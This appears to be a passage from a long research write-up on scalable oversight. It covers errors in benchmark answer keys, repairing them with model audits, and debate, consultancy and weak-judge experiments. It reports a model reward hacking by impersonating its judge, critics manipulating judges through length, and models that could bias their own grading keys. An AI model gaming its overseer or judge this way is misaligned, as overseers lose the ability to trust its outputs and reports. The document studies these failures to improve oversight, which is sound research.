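An error rate of e in the key lowers every score by e and multiplies the gaps between models by 1 − 4e/3. At e = 5%, each gap shrinks by about 7%, and the order changes only by chance. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports 1,000 simulations in which researchers flipped labels at random, at rates based on observed errors and at higher rates. Model rankings barely moved, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. The researchers note that this doesn't rule out systematic bias, which shared mistakes would cause.

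Correcting real answer keys often leaves the order of the models intact too. When Zhai and colleagues rescored seven models on their revised exam, accuracy rose by about 8 to 11.5 points, and the only change in rank was that a tie for fourth was broken. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that correcting 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, left rankings broadly similar.

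Model rankings are less stable when faulty questions account for more of the difference between models' scores. On just the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues had revised, GPT-5.2 went from third place to first. In an older example from image recognition, Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) recounts that correcting the labels didn't change the model rankings on two full sets. But when the researchers increased the share of formerly mislabeled images by 6 percentage points and scored them with the corrected labels, a small model overtook a larger one. The larger models had learned more of the systematic labeling mistakes in their training data.

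On a saturated set, a few errors can change how models rank. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of which about 5% are invalid. The model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the set was revised and second from the top afterwards.

GPT-6 Astra leads GPQA's validators by 15 points on Diamond. Under the 2e limit, key errors can't account for that lead unless more than 7.5% of the recorded answers are wrong. The 17 models on Vals AI's list are all within about three points of each other, so just four errors in the 198-answer key could in principle reverse the order of any two of them.

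Smaller differences between two oversight methods can be trusted if people using either method are equally likely to repeat the key's mistakes. This is more plausible when both groups consult the same model and the same sources than when one group has a textbook and the other has the original data. A partial check is to drop the doubtful questions and see whether the result changes. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, removing 140 flagged questions changed the average gap between the two methods from 4.1 to 4.4 points. But the flags came from disagreements between models and the key, so questions on which they made the same mistake were not removed.

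## Correcting an answer key with help from the models it grades

Models that outscore the experts can also find mistakes in the experts' answers, so researchers can use them to repair an old question set without paying specialists to check all of it again. The repair has six steps:

1. Flag the questions on which strong models disagree with the key.
2. Collect written reasons for the models' answer and for the recorded one.
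3. Ask experts to judge which answer has the better support, rather than to answer the question afresh.
4. Correct the key or the wording, and remove any question that nobody can repair.
5. Publish the result as a new, numbered version with a list of changes.
6. Rescore every model and every person on the new version.

The last step includes the expert baseline and the overseers' scores, so researchers need to keep people's individual answers as well as their totals.

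### How many errors the flags catch

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), reviewers made an unusually thorough manual check of the benchmark MMLU, re-annotating 5,700 questions across all 57 subjects and releasing them as MMLU-Redux. The errors they found range from copying slips, where the source gives B and MMLU records C, to questions that lack the context needed to answer them. The paper reports errors in 57% of the virology questions they analyzed. Because the reviewers didn't select questions by whether a model disagreed with the answer key, their corrections can show how many errors people would miss by checking only the questions where a model disagrees.

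Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder made that comparison in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same option and the key had a different one. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of these. Yue and Vance found 29 more wrong keys among the other 35 and couldn't settle the last six.

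The key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose a different option from the models. A typical error was on a question about an American import of a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both net exports and GDP fall, while the models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same.

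Unanimous disagreement is thus a very reliable sign of a wrong key, but it misses most wrong keys. Of the 85 keys in the comparison that MMLU-Redux had corrected, all 12 models disagreed with the original answer on only 34, or 40%. This could happen even if the models rarely share the key's mistakes, because a single weak model can break the unanimity. If each model independently got 93% of the wrong-key questions right, all 12 would be right together on only about 42%.

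The 40% also allows a rough estimate of how many errors remain. If unanimity catches unknown errors as often as known ones, and it caught 63, then the 5,406 questions contain about 158 errors. The two reviews together have found 114, which would leave about 44.

Researchers can catch more errors by loosening the unanimity rule, but experts then have more disputes to judge. Of the medical questions that all 12 of its main models had missed, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) flagged those where at least eight had chosen the same option. Other automatic signals have done no better than unanimity so far. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several on 373 questions with nine known flaws. They beat random inspection but caught only two to four of the nine. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, few enough that its reviewers could examine every one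 that even a single strong model disputes.

### FrontierMath version 2

Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems, and others reviewed them blind. According to systems-analysis.ru, a second review of 35 problems still found two wrong answers and six cases of missing assumptions, which suggests that at most 23% of the problems have serious faults.

In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, but held back new scores until people had reviewed them thoroughly. A month later it released the second version. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives these counts:

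| | Before | Corrected | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The review changed or removed 42% of the set. The model rankings stayed broadly similar, as Backlist reported, but a repair on this scale can change the scores a great deal. FrontierMath problems have open answers, so a wrong solution rarely matches a wrong key by luck. If every fault cost a correct solver the point, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old version. A model able to solve half the problems would have gone from 29% to 50%, while one able to solve a quarter would have gone from about 15% to 25%. The gap between them grows from 14.5 points to 25. (The real changes were probably smaller, because a solver can sometimes guess what a faulty problem was meant to ask.)

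### Errors in the grader

Open answers can also be graded wrongly. Truong and colleagues list grading faults alongside ambiguous questions and wrong keys, and give the example of a grader that rejects "4.00" because the key has "4". Rescoring a repaired set with such a grader would bring back some of the errors.

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, found both kinds of trouble in Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. A mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647 of them, partly to fix formatting, and tagged 247 as unsuitable for a grader that only compares final answers. Of these 247, 115 asked for a proof, 54 asked for an estimate and 61 had originally come with a picture, which was usually missing. GPT-5 correctly replied that it couldn't solve 28 of the picture problems without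 the missing information, but one automatic grader marked all 28 replies wrong and the other marked 27 wrong.

The revised set is called Omni-MATH-2. On its 4,181 untagged problems, Ballon and colleagues compared Omni-Judge, the grading model made for the original set, with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Changing the grader changed the ranking of five leading models and put Gemini 3 Pro first. The graders disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of those. Fourteen involved faults in the dataset, including 11 wrong or incomplete recorded answers. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases, mostly because it couldn't tell whether two expressions were equal.

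One of the 11 asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The recorded answer lists four pairs. GPT-5 gave every pair with m² + n² = 5(mn − 1), which includes (9, 2), since 85 = 5 × 17. GPT-5 mini was told to treat the recorded answer as correct, so it marked GPT-5 wrong. Omni-Judge accepted GPT-5's answer, though for bad reasons. A more capable grader therefore applies a wrong key more consistently, and researchers should repair the key before they upgrade the grader. Omni-MATH-2 doesn't finish that repair, because Ballon and colleagues reported the errors they found while checking the graders and did not review the recorded answers systematically.

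### Why experts should judge disputes

In the third step of the procedure, experts compare two answers with reasons. The evidence for this approach comes from *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), in which experts checked long research reports that AI agents had written from the scientific literature. The experts had to decide whether individual sentences were supported, contradicted or impossible to settle.

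The experts were PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each proposed six research questions in areas where they had published as first author, then picked the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the sentences they checked were hidden tests with known answers. To make a false one, the researchers inserted an error into a genuine sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect. They only had to confirm that their change had made the sentence wrong, which is much easier than checking an arbitrary scientific claim. For the true ones, they chose narrow claims with an explicit citation, and a model and then a person compared each claim with the cited source. The experts knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

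Working alone, the experts got 60.8% of the tests right. Huang and colleagues then used a method called Audit-then-Score. A model checks the same claims, and wherever it disagrees with the current benchmark, it submits its verdict with evidence. An auditor, here one of the experts, compares the model's reasons with the recorded ones and accepts the change if the model's are stronger. The accepted changes make up the next version, and the researchers score the model only against that version. Huang and colleagues count four rounds, starting with the experts' solo work and followed by three audits of increasingly strong systems.

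| Round | System the experts audited | Right on hidden tests | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

Three rounds of auditing took about half as much expert time as the first round alone. A replay of the data suggests that some of the auditing was optional. Auditing a random three quarters of the disputes in each round would have reached 89.5%, but auditing a quarter would have reached only 76.2%.

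Of the 143 hidden tests in the final test set, 120 were planted errors, so someone who marked every sentence as unsupported would have scored 84%. This assumes that the score treats "contradicted" and "impossible to settle" as the same verdict, as the paper's comparison of models does. The experts' score of 60.8% is therefore mainly evidence that they overlook errors planted in plausible text, and weaker evidence of how often they wrongly reject a true claim. Because most of the tests were errors, some of the later gain could also have come from the models making the experts more suspicious in general. The experts always saw a model's reasons when they looked again, so the study can't separate the effect of those reasons from the effect of a second look. Testing equal numbers of true and false items, and having one group recheck without a model, would settle both doubts.

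Still, 90.9% is better than treating every answer as suspect could achieve. The result makes sense because an auditor already has the relevant paper, while an expert working alone has to find it before judging what it shows.

### Is the model rewriting its own exam?

When a model can challenge the answer key used to grade it, the revised key may favor the model's answers over correct ones. This could happen in three ways, and DeepFact's records give some idea of how large an effect two of them have.

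A model won't flag an error it shares. In DeepFact's first audit round, the expert and the model were both wrong on 16 of the 143 hidden tests, and all 16 stayed wrong. Stronger models helped later, reducing the number of wrong verdicts from 28 after the first audit to 13 after the third. Using a stronger model helps when the weaker one missed something, but it wouldn't help with a mistake in a standard textbook that every model has learned.

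Experts may also give in to a well-written argument for a wrong answer. They switched to the wrong verdict on four of the 23 tests where they had been right and the model wrong. They switched to the right verdict on 32 of the 40 tests where they had been wrong and the model right. The audit therefore corrected eight verdicts for each one it made wrong, a much better ratio than participants achieved in the study by Recchia and colleagues. But these models had not been trained to win disputes, and a model with that training might mislead experts more often.

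The remaining problem is bias towards the models that flag labels. If reviewers check only the labels a model disputes, they can raise its score but never lower it. When Huang and colleagues audited their system's disagreements with two older fact-checking sets, its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on one and from 82% to 93% on the other. Most of the disputed labels may well have been faulty, but no one checked for faulty labels among those the system had matched.

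This can be unfair to other models. Suppose a set has 10 questions with wrong keys, numbered 1 to 10. Model A answers 1 to 6 correctly, Model B answers 5 to 10 correctly, and each repeats the key's mistakes on the rest.

| On the 10 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 6 | 6 |
| Points before any audit | 4 | 4 |
| Points after an audit of A's disputes | 10 | 2 |
| Points after an audit of both models' disputes | 6 | 6 |

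Auditing A's disputes produces six valid corrections and no mistakes. But it also puts A eight questions ahead of an equally good model, or four percentage points on a 200-question set. That lead is larger than the spread in GPQA Diamond scores among the 17 leading models Vals AI lists.

*The Shared Word* (2026), which tests models on Dutch word puzzles, describes running into this problem. Its researchers first reviewed the wrong answers of a few models and one person, looking for valid solutions that the key lacked, and then realized that this was unfair to everyone else. They could not review all 18,866 different wrong answers, so they also checked every one that had come up at least six times, and rescored all the experiments with the longer key.

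### Safeguards

Flagging with models from several developers reduces this bias, but a model's developer is a poor guide to how independent its errors are. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the larger Qwen model's errors were more similar to the Gemma model's than to the smaller Qwen model's. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found that models with similar accuracy on GPQA can still disagree a good deal, so a well-chosen panel should expose errors that one model would miss. Researchers can choose the panel by measuring how often candidate models make the same mistakes on questions whose answers are beyond doubt.

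Hidden known-answer items, like DeepFact's, test the rest of the process. Reviewers can add wrong keys to see how many the models flag, and disputes against correct keys to see how often the experts wrongly accept them. In the neighbouring field of checking policy research papers, *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) found that the best models caught about 30% of known errors in early 2025 and 99% in July 2026. Such tests can't show whether models would catch an error that comes from a misconception they hold themselves, because researchers have to know about an error before they can test for it.

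To find errors that the models share with the key, someone has to check answers on which they agree. A random sample helps, but it has to be large. If reviewers checked 60 such answers and found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 5%. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-6 Astra and the key agree on about 191 answers. After a clean check of 60, as many as seven of the 191 could still be wrong, which is also the number of answers on which the model and the key disagree. It would be better to check all 191, against original measurements or calculations where these exist.

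Replacing the expert auditor with a model is cheaper but adds a further risk, because model judges tend to prefer their own output. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on 20 newer models, and this preference was one of only three effects that had grown stronger. The risk seems to depend on the task. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) had three models grade short answers in English and Kiswahili and found no meaningful favouritism towards models from the same provider, perhaps because a short answer has little style to recognize. Huang and colleagues plan to use model auditors for most future updates, with a new expert audit whenever changes have affected more than 5% of verdicts. They worry that the benchmark could otherwise drift towards the reasoning style of the models that maintain it.

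Who runs the audit also matters. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, yet the benchmark is used to compare OpenAI's models with its competitors' models. Outside reviews would help, and Epoch AI has started to provide them for other benchmarks through Benchmark Reviews, a project that Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

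### What a repaired key restores

Correcting the answer key well makes scores accurate again, so researchers can tell whether one overseer is better than another without rewarding overseers who repeat the key's mistakes.

Correcting the answer key can't put the model back below the experts, and it will usually move the model further above them. If reviewers of GPQA Diamond settle five of GPT-6 Astra's seven or so disputes in its favour, its score will rise from 96.3% to about 99%. The validators' score will probably fall, because every Diamond question has at least one validator who chose the recorded answer and would lose the point if that answer changed. Even if their score stayed at 81.3%, the model would move from 1.25 to 1.3 on the scale from non-experts (0) to experts (1). The same is true of some medical question sets. The strongest models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested already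 exceed the human-expert baseline on two of four benchmarks, and correcting the keys is unlikely to change that.

In the original sandwiching design, the experts judged the result without relying on the model. A corrected key can lose this independence. If experts settle a dispute by reading the model's argument, they are doing much the same thing as an overseer in a debate experiment, so testing debate on the corrected set partly checks the method against itself. Corrections that rest on a calculation or a published measurement don't have this problem. The list of changes should therefore record what settled each dispute, so that researchers can exclude questions settled only by the model's argument.

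## Using an old question set with weaker overseers, weaker models or withheld information

Sandwiching requires a model that scores above non-experts and below experts. A model that overtakes the experts on a question set fails only the second condition, since non-experts still score far below it. Researchers can keep the questions and change something else, such as who oversees the model, which model is overseen, or which answer the model has to defend.

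Some of these changes fix less than they seem to. Replacing human overseers with a small AI model may widen the gap between the overseer and GPT-6 Astra, but Astra's seven or so disputed answers on GPQA Diamond stay as doubtful as before. The source of the wrong answers matters most. Recognizing the model's own mistakes takes someone who knows better than the model, whereas researchers already know which answers are wrong if they put them there on purpose.

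| Change to the experiment | Source of the wrong answers | Must experts outscore the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The model argues for an answer that researchers assign | The assignment | No |
| Researchers plant an error in a worked solution | The planted error | No |
| A weaker AI model oversees | The model's own mistakes | Yes, unless a computer can check the answers |
| An older model answers | The older model's own mistakes | Yes, and they often still do |
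| The overseer gets less time or text | The model's own mistakes | Yes, but ordinary readers with the full text may be expert enough |
| Only the user knows the goal | The model's ignorance of the goal | No |

### Assigning the model a side

In consultancy, a model tries to convince a judge that one answer is right, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Researchers usually assign the model the right answer half the time and a wrong answer otherwise. In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers, and the judge picks one. The judge is the overseer and can be a person or a weaker model.

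For both designs the answer key must be right, but the experts need not outperform the model. Suppose researchers have GPT-6 Astra defend a wrong answer on half of GPQA Diamond. This gives them 99 wrong arguments, instead of the roughly seven they would get from the model's own answers, and they know which ones are wrong because they assigned them. No expert has to settle a dispute with the model, so it doesn't matter that the model would beat the experts on the same questions. An overseer who accepts every argument would score 50%, compared with 96.3% on the model's own answers. To improve on that 50%, the overseer only has to correct wrong answers at a higher rate than they change right ones to wrong ones, whereas with the model's own answers the first rate would have to be 26 times the second.

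Errors in the answer key also matter less with assigned sides. If six of the 198 recorded answers are wrong, they could account for most of the model's own disagreements with the key, but they can shift an overseer's score by at most about three percentage points.

This kind of test doesn't get easier as models improve. Recchia and colleagues report that in a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. In debates, stronger debaters made them more accurate.

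In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debate from assigned sides. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair concerns whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

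The judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). Judges who instead questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is encouraging for debate, but less so than the 16-point gain suggests, because the debate group started below 50% and anything that confused judges into guessing would have raised their score by almost nine points. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that the difference between the two final scores could easily be chance.

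Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that no subject expert checked their statements. This is a weakness because their design depends on a correct answer key. A question set that models have outgrown would be better material if its key has been well corrected, because specialists have already spent years arguing over its answers.

### Planting errors in worked solutions

Researchers can also turn a correct solution into a flawed one. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPQA Diamond. A version of GPT-4 rewrote the explanation for each question as numbered steps, then drafted a second solution that argued for a wrong answer. Twenty experts, 17 of them with PhDs in relevant fields, reviewed both. They changed 165 of the 198 flawed drafts, trying where they could to make the errors subtle enough to deceive a non-expert with time to search the web. The dataset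 records the first incorrect step in each flawed solution.

The result, GPQA Diamond Plus, covers 191 of the 198 questions. The researchers marked the other seven as unreliable because their experts disagreed with the original question writers.

Someone who reverses a sign in a correct derivation knows which step is wrong, even if a model could have produced the derivation faster and more reliably. So the experts don't need to be better than the model, as with an assigned side. But the original solution must be correct, because any error already in it would go unrecorded.

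If a dataset records the faulty step in each flawed solution, overseers can be tested on finding it. This is a stricter test, because an overseer who guesses will reject half the flawed solutions but will rarely name the right step. In an updated version of *FindTheFlaws* that tested newer models (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct GPQA solutions from flawed ones, but worse at finding the error. The best model found the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. OpenAI's o3 found it in 79% when shown both the correct and the flawed solution and told which was which. Because o3 still disagreed with the experts on the rest, some of the errors may not have a clear location, and 100% may be out of reach.

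These models are from 2025, and current ones may find nearly every error that has a clear location. If so, the set would be of little use for ranking models by their critiques, but it could still show whether people find the errors with a model's help.

The main drawback is that the errors are less realistic. Recchia and colleagues note that they may differ from those of a deceptive model or one trained in debate. The experts also edited drafts from an older model, so the set may lack the kinds of error that a stronger model would produce.

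### A weaker AI model as the judge

AI judges cost little, and researchers can choose one at almost any level of ability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) surveyed existing benchmarks for their study of such judges, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and found that most were saturated or had unreliable labels. They chose 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles. A computer can check the answers to both, so the study didn't need experts who could outperform the models.

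One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. Another copy, the critic, chose whether to agree, so neither copy was assigned a side. The weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, in which a model defends the answer it prefers and there is no critic. This is a tougher baseline than ordinary consultancy, in which the model has to defend a false answer half the time.

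| Stronger model and judge | Task | Stronger model alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
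| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The gains are in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. The first gain in the table shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, and nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than later rounds of argument.

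Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when it judged without a critic, but in only 16–31% when it had one, and then it mostly summarized what the critic had said. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both conditions before using debate, though they acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

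Where debate helped, the judge scored within three points of the critic, so copying the critic would have worked about as well, just as copying the model did in the human studies. The critics had no instruction to mislead anyone, and relying on a judge who scores about the same as the critic is safe only to the extent that the critic is honest.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a weaker judge to train a model. They gave competition-style mathematics problems to a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash and rewarded it whenever the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite accepted its solution. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The model's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only for evaluation.

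Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems, which is known as reward hacking. Its solutions began to include comments impersonating the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost all of them did. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic was trained too, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The critic raised peak accuracy by only about two points, but preventing the later decline matters more, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

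The critic can also manipulate the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its statements to 150 words or fewer, and they think debate training without such restrictions probably leads to judge hacking by default.

A judge may also already know the answers. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI judges, most of which could pick the true statement about 85% of the time or more before reading them, probably because they had learned the facts in training. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

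Carro and colleagues say the gap between the debaters and the commercial judges may have been too narrow. They suggest that debate may work best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters nor too far below them, but they did not vary the gap directly. Their human judges, who were presumably the furthest below the debaters, did benefit from debate.

To study how prior beliefs affect verdicts, they also instructed AI judges to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. Across both groups, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. When it was assigned the false belief, its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the judges had instructions both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A changed answer may therefore show how a model balances the two instructions rather than whether an argument persuaded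 it.

### An older model, or a newer one with less room to think

The simplest option is to use a weaker model that never outperformed the experts. On GPQA, GPT-4 scored close to the non-experts and o1 scored just below the validators, so a model between the two would suit a new experiment. Researchers would keep the whole original design, in which the model makes natural mistakes and the experts know enough to recognize them.

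Recchia and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can still use saturated sets to test whether a method helps weak judges evaluate models of moderate ability. They add that methods that work on unsaturated sets may be more likely to work on future models.

An older model's mistakes are also easier to detect. In the confirmation-bias study, many participants who overcame GPT-3.5's wrong answers had noticed it contradicting itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deception. A method could therefore pass every test with a 2023 model by exploiting a weakness that newer models have largely lost.

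Researchers who can't get an old model may still be able to use its saved answers. One part of *FindTheFlaws* contains a GPT-4 model's long answers to medical exam questions, along with doctors' comments on their errors. *FindTheFlaws* chose the questions so that 80% of the model's answers disagreed with the key. But the doctors each agreed with the key only 51–59% of the time, even after spending a median of about half an hour per question. Selecting questions that a model gets wrong also tends to select questions whose keys are wrong, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam. *FindTheFlaws* set aside 97 of its 319 questions because neither doctor had chosen the key's answer.

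Researchers can also restrict a newer model. Kenton and colleagues describe a study by Wells and colleagues in which the model had nearly mastered the mathematics problems. Apparently for this reason, the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, a few hundred words. The limit brings back mistakes, but the model may make them because it ran out of space, and an overseer could learn to spot such mistakes without following the mathematics.

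Researchers need to recheck the gap between the model and the experts whenever they change the model. In March 2025, experts clearly outscored every model that Recchia and colleagues had tested at finding errors in arguments about Lojban. By the time of the updated paper, o3 had caught up, and the best model and the expert baseline both scored about 87%.

### Withholding time or text from the overseer

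Researchers can make an overseer less knowledgeable by restricting access to the material. Bowman and colleagues allowed only five minutes for a long story. Several debate studies hid the story from the judge entirely but let the debaters quote from it.

A practical advantage of reading tests is that anyone with the full text and enough time can check the answer key. Hiding the text also works with AI judges if the story is new to them, because they can't have learned the answer in training. Carro and colleagues think this partly explains why AI judges gained more from debate in earlier hidden-text experiments than in their own.

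However, Elasky and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank when the judge could also read the passage. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting text the judge couldn't see, rather than from the judge weighing arguments better. People supervising a more capable model may have all the relevant text and still not understand it.

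This option would help little with GPQA. The questions contain everything the overseer needs except expertise. Giving outsiders less time would lower a score that is already low enough, and there would still be no experts who outperform the model.

### Goals that only the user knows

All the designs so far depend on facts that the model might learn. Zhou and colleagues instead used what a particular user wants as the target, because the model can't look that up. In their website experiment, the user has a detailed specification in mind but begins with only a short request, such as one for a recipe-sharing platform. The model has to discover the rest by asking.

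Their method breaks the project into a tree of small decisions. At each one, the user picks or ranks options, or says they don't care or don't know, and the model revises its later questions based on the answer. The score is the share of the user's requirements that the final specification meets. On 37 test cases, GPT-5 met 67% with this method, 50% after an ordinary conversation and 48% when OpenAI's coding tool wrote the specification without asking anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained much less, meeting 62% with the method and 60% when Anthropic's coding tool asked no questions.

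The answer key is right by definition because it lists what the user wants, and general knowledge can't make a model a better authority on that. However, this design no longer tests whether overseers can recognize a false claim. Users only have to notice that the model has misunderstood them, which they may be able to do without any technical knowledge.

The simulated users could also consult the full specification, while real customers often work out what they want as they go. One real non-expert tried ten cases, again with requirements the researchers had supplied, and the scores rose as the interaction went on. This is promising, but results from one person can't show how well the method would work for users in general.

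### Does an artificial gap resemble a real one?

The main objection to these designs is that supervising a model that knows more than anyone may be a different problem. A judge who hasn't seen a text has a specific, known weakness, but people overseeing such a model won't know what they are missing. Kenton and colleagues raise a version of this objection to their own work, in which the judge and the trained model have similar architectures and training data. The gap between people and a superhuman model may cause different kinds of failure. Assigned lies are also artificial, because a dangerous model might believe its own mistake or choose when to deceive.

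The usual reply is that the relative gap between overseer and model is what matters. If a method lets a small model supervise a medium-sized one, it might also let people supervise a model equally far above them. Kenton and colleagues suggest another defence, that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next. A weaker AI judge would then be a realistic part of the test rather than a substitute for a person.

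The results don't support the simplest form of this reply, in which only the size of the gap matters, because similar gaps gave different results. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped a judge that was 8.5 points behind its debater at solving problems, but not judges that were 8.7 and 13.2 points behind. Carro and colleagues found that the same kind of debate helped people but not most AI judges. The evidence better fits a narrower version, in which the gap in recognizing wrong answers matters, together with the judge's willingness to check.

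One result suggests that a handicap can behave like a real weakness. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The model then learned more quickly to fool it. Adding a round in which the model answered the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge. The researchers did not compare the handicapped judge with a smaller model of similar ability, which would have tested the objection more directly.

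The evidence on models told to lie is less reassuring. Before training began, Kenton and colleagues also told their model to give wrong answers. Its early attempts were clumsy, with leaps in logic and even remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because that earned more reward. The researchers call this a mild test and leave the study of models that have learned to mislead for future work.

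Assigning sides also changes how much the overseer trusts the model. Someone who knows that a consultant is wrong half the time has little reason to believe it, but someone supervising a highly accurate model has more reason to. Recchia and colleagues argue that this trust can bias overseers even if they never see the model's answer, as long as they can guess it. In 2025 they knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model. The experiments by Carro and colleagues don't provide one, because their consultant argued for assigned answers.

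Researchers can test for this bias because they assign the sides and so decide how often the model is wrong. On GPQA Diamond, they could have the model defend the right answer 90% of the time and tell the overseers so, which would still leave about 20 wrong arguments. To do better than accepting every answer, an overseer would then have to correct wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which they spoil right ones. If a method works when the model is wrong half the time but fails when it is wrong a tenth of the time, it probably depends on overseers being more suspicious than they would be of a model they had good reason to trust.

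## Building replacement sets whose answers can be checked without an expert

Some answers can be checked without relying on an expert's answer, which is a poor standard for a model that outperforms the expert. A computer program can confirm that a solution works, a proof checker can confirm that every step of a proof follows, and an election result can settle a prediction about who will win. Scores on such tasks remain reliable even if a model is better at them than any living person. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests problems that people can't solve but a program can grade as one successor to saturated tests such as GPQA.

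### A program, a proof checker or an event

A program can determine whether an answer is correct if the problem has a generator-verifier gap, meaning a solution is hard to find but easy to check. For decades nobody could produce a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. An ordinary computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* marks this problem as solved by AI in August 2026, after a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution by three people and the company's model Claude.

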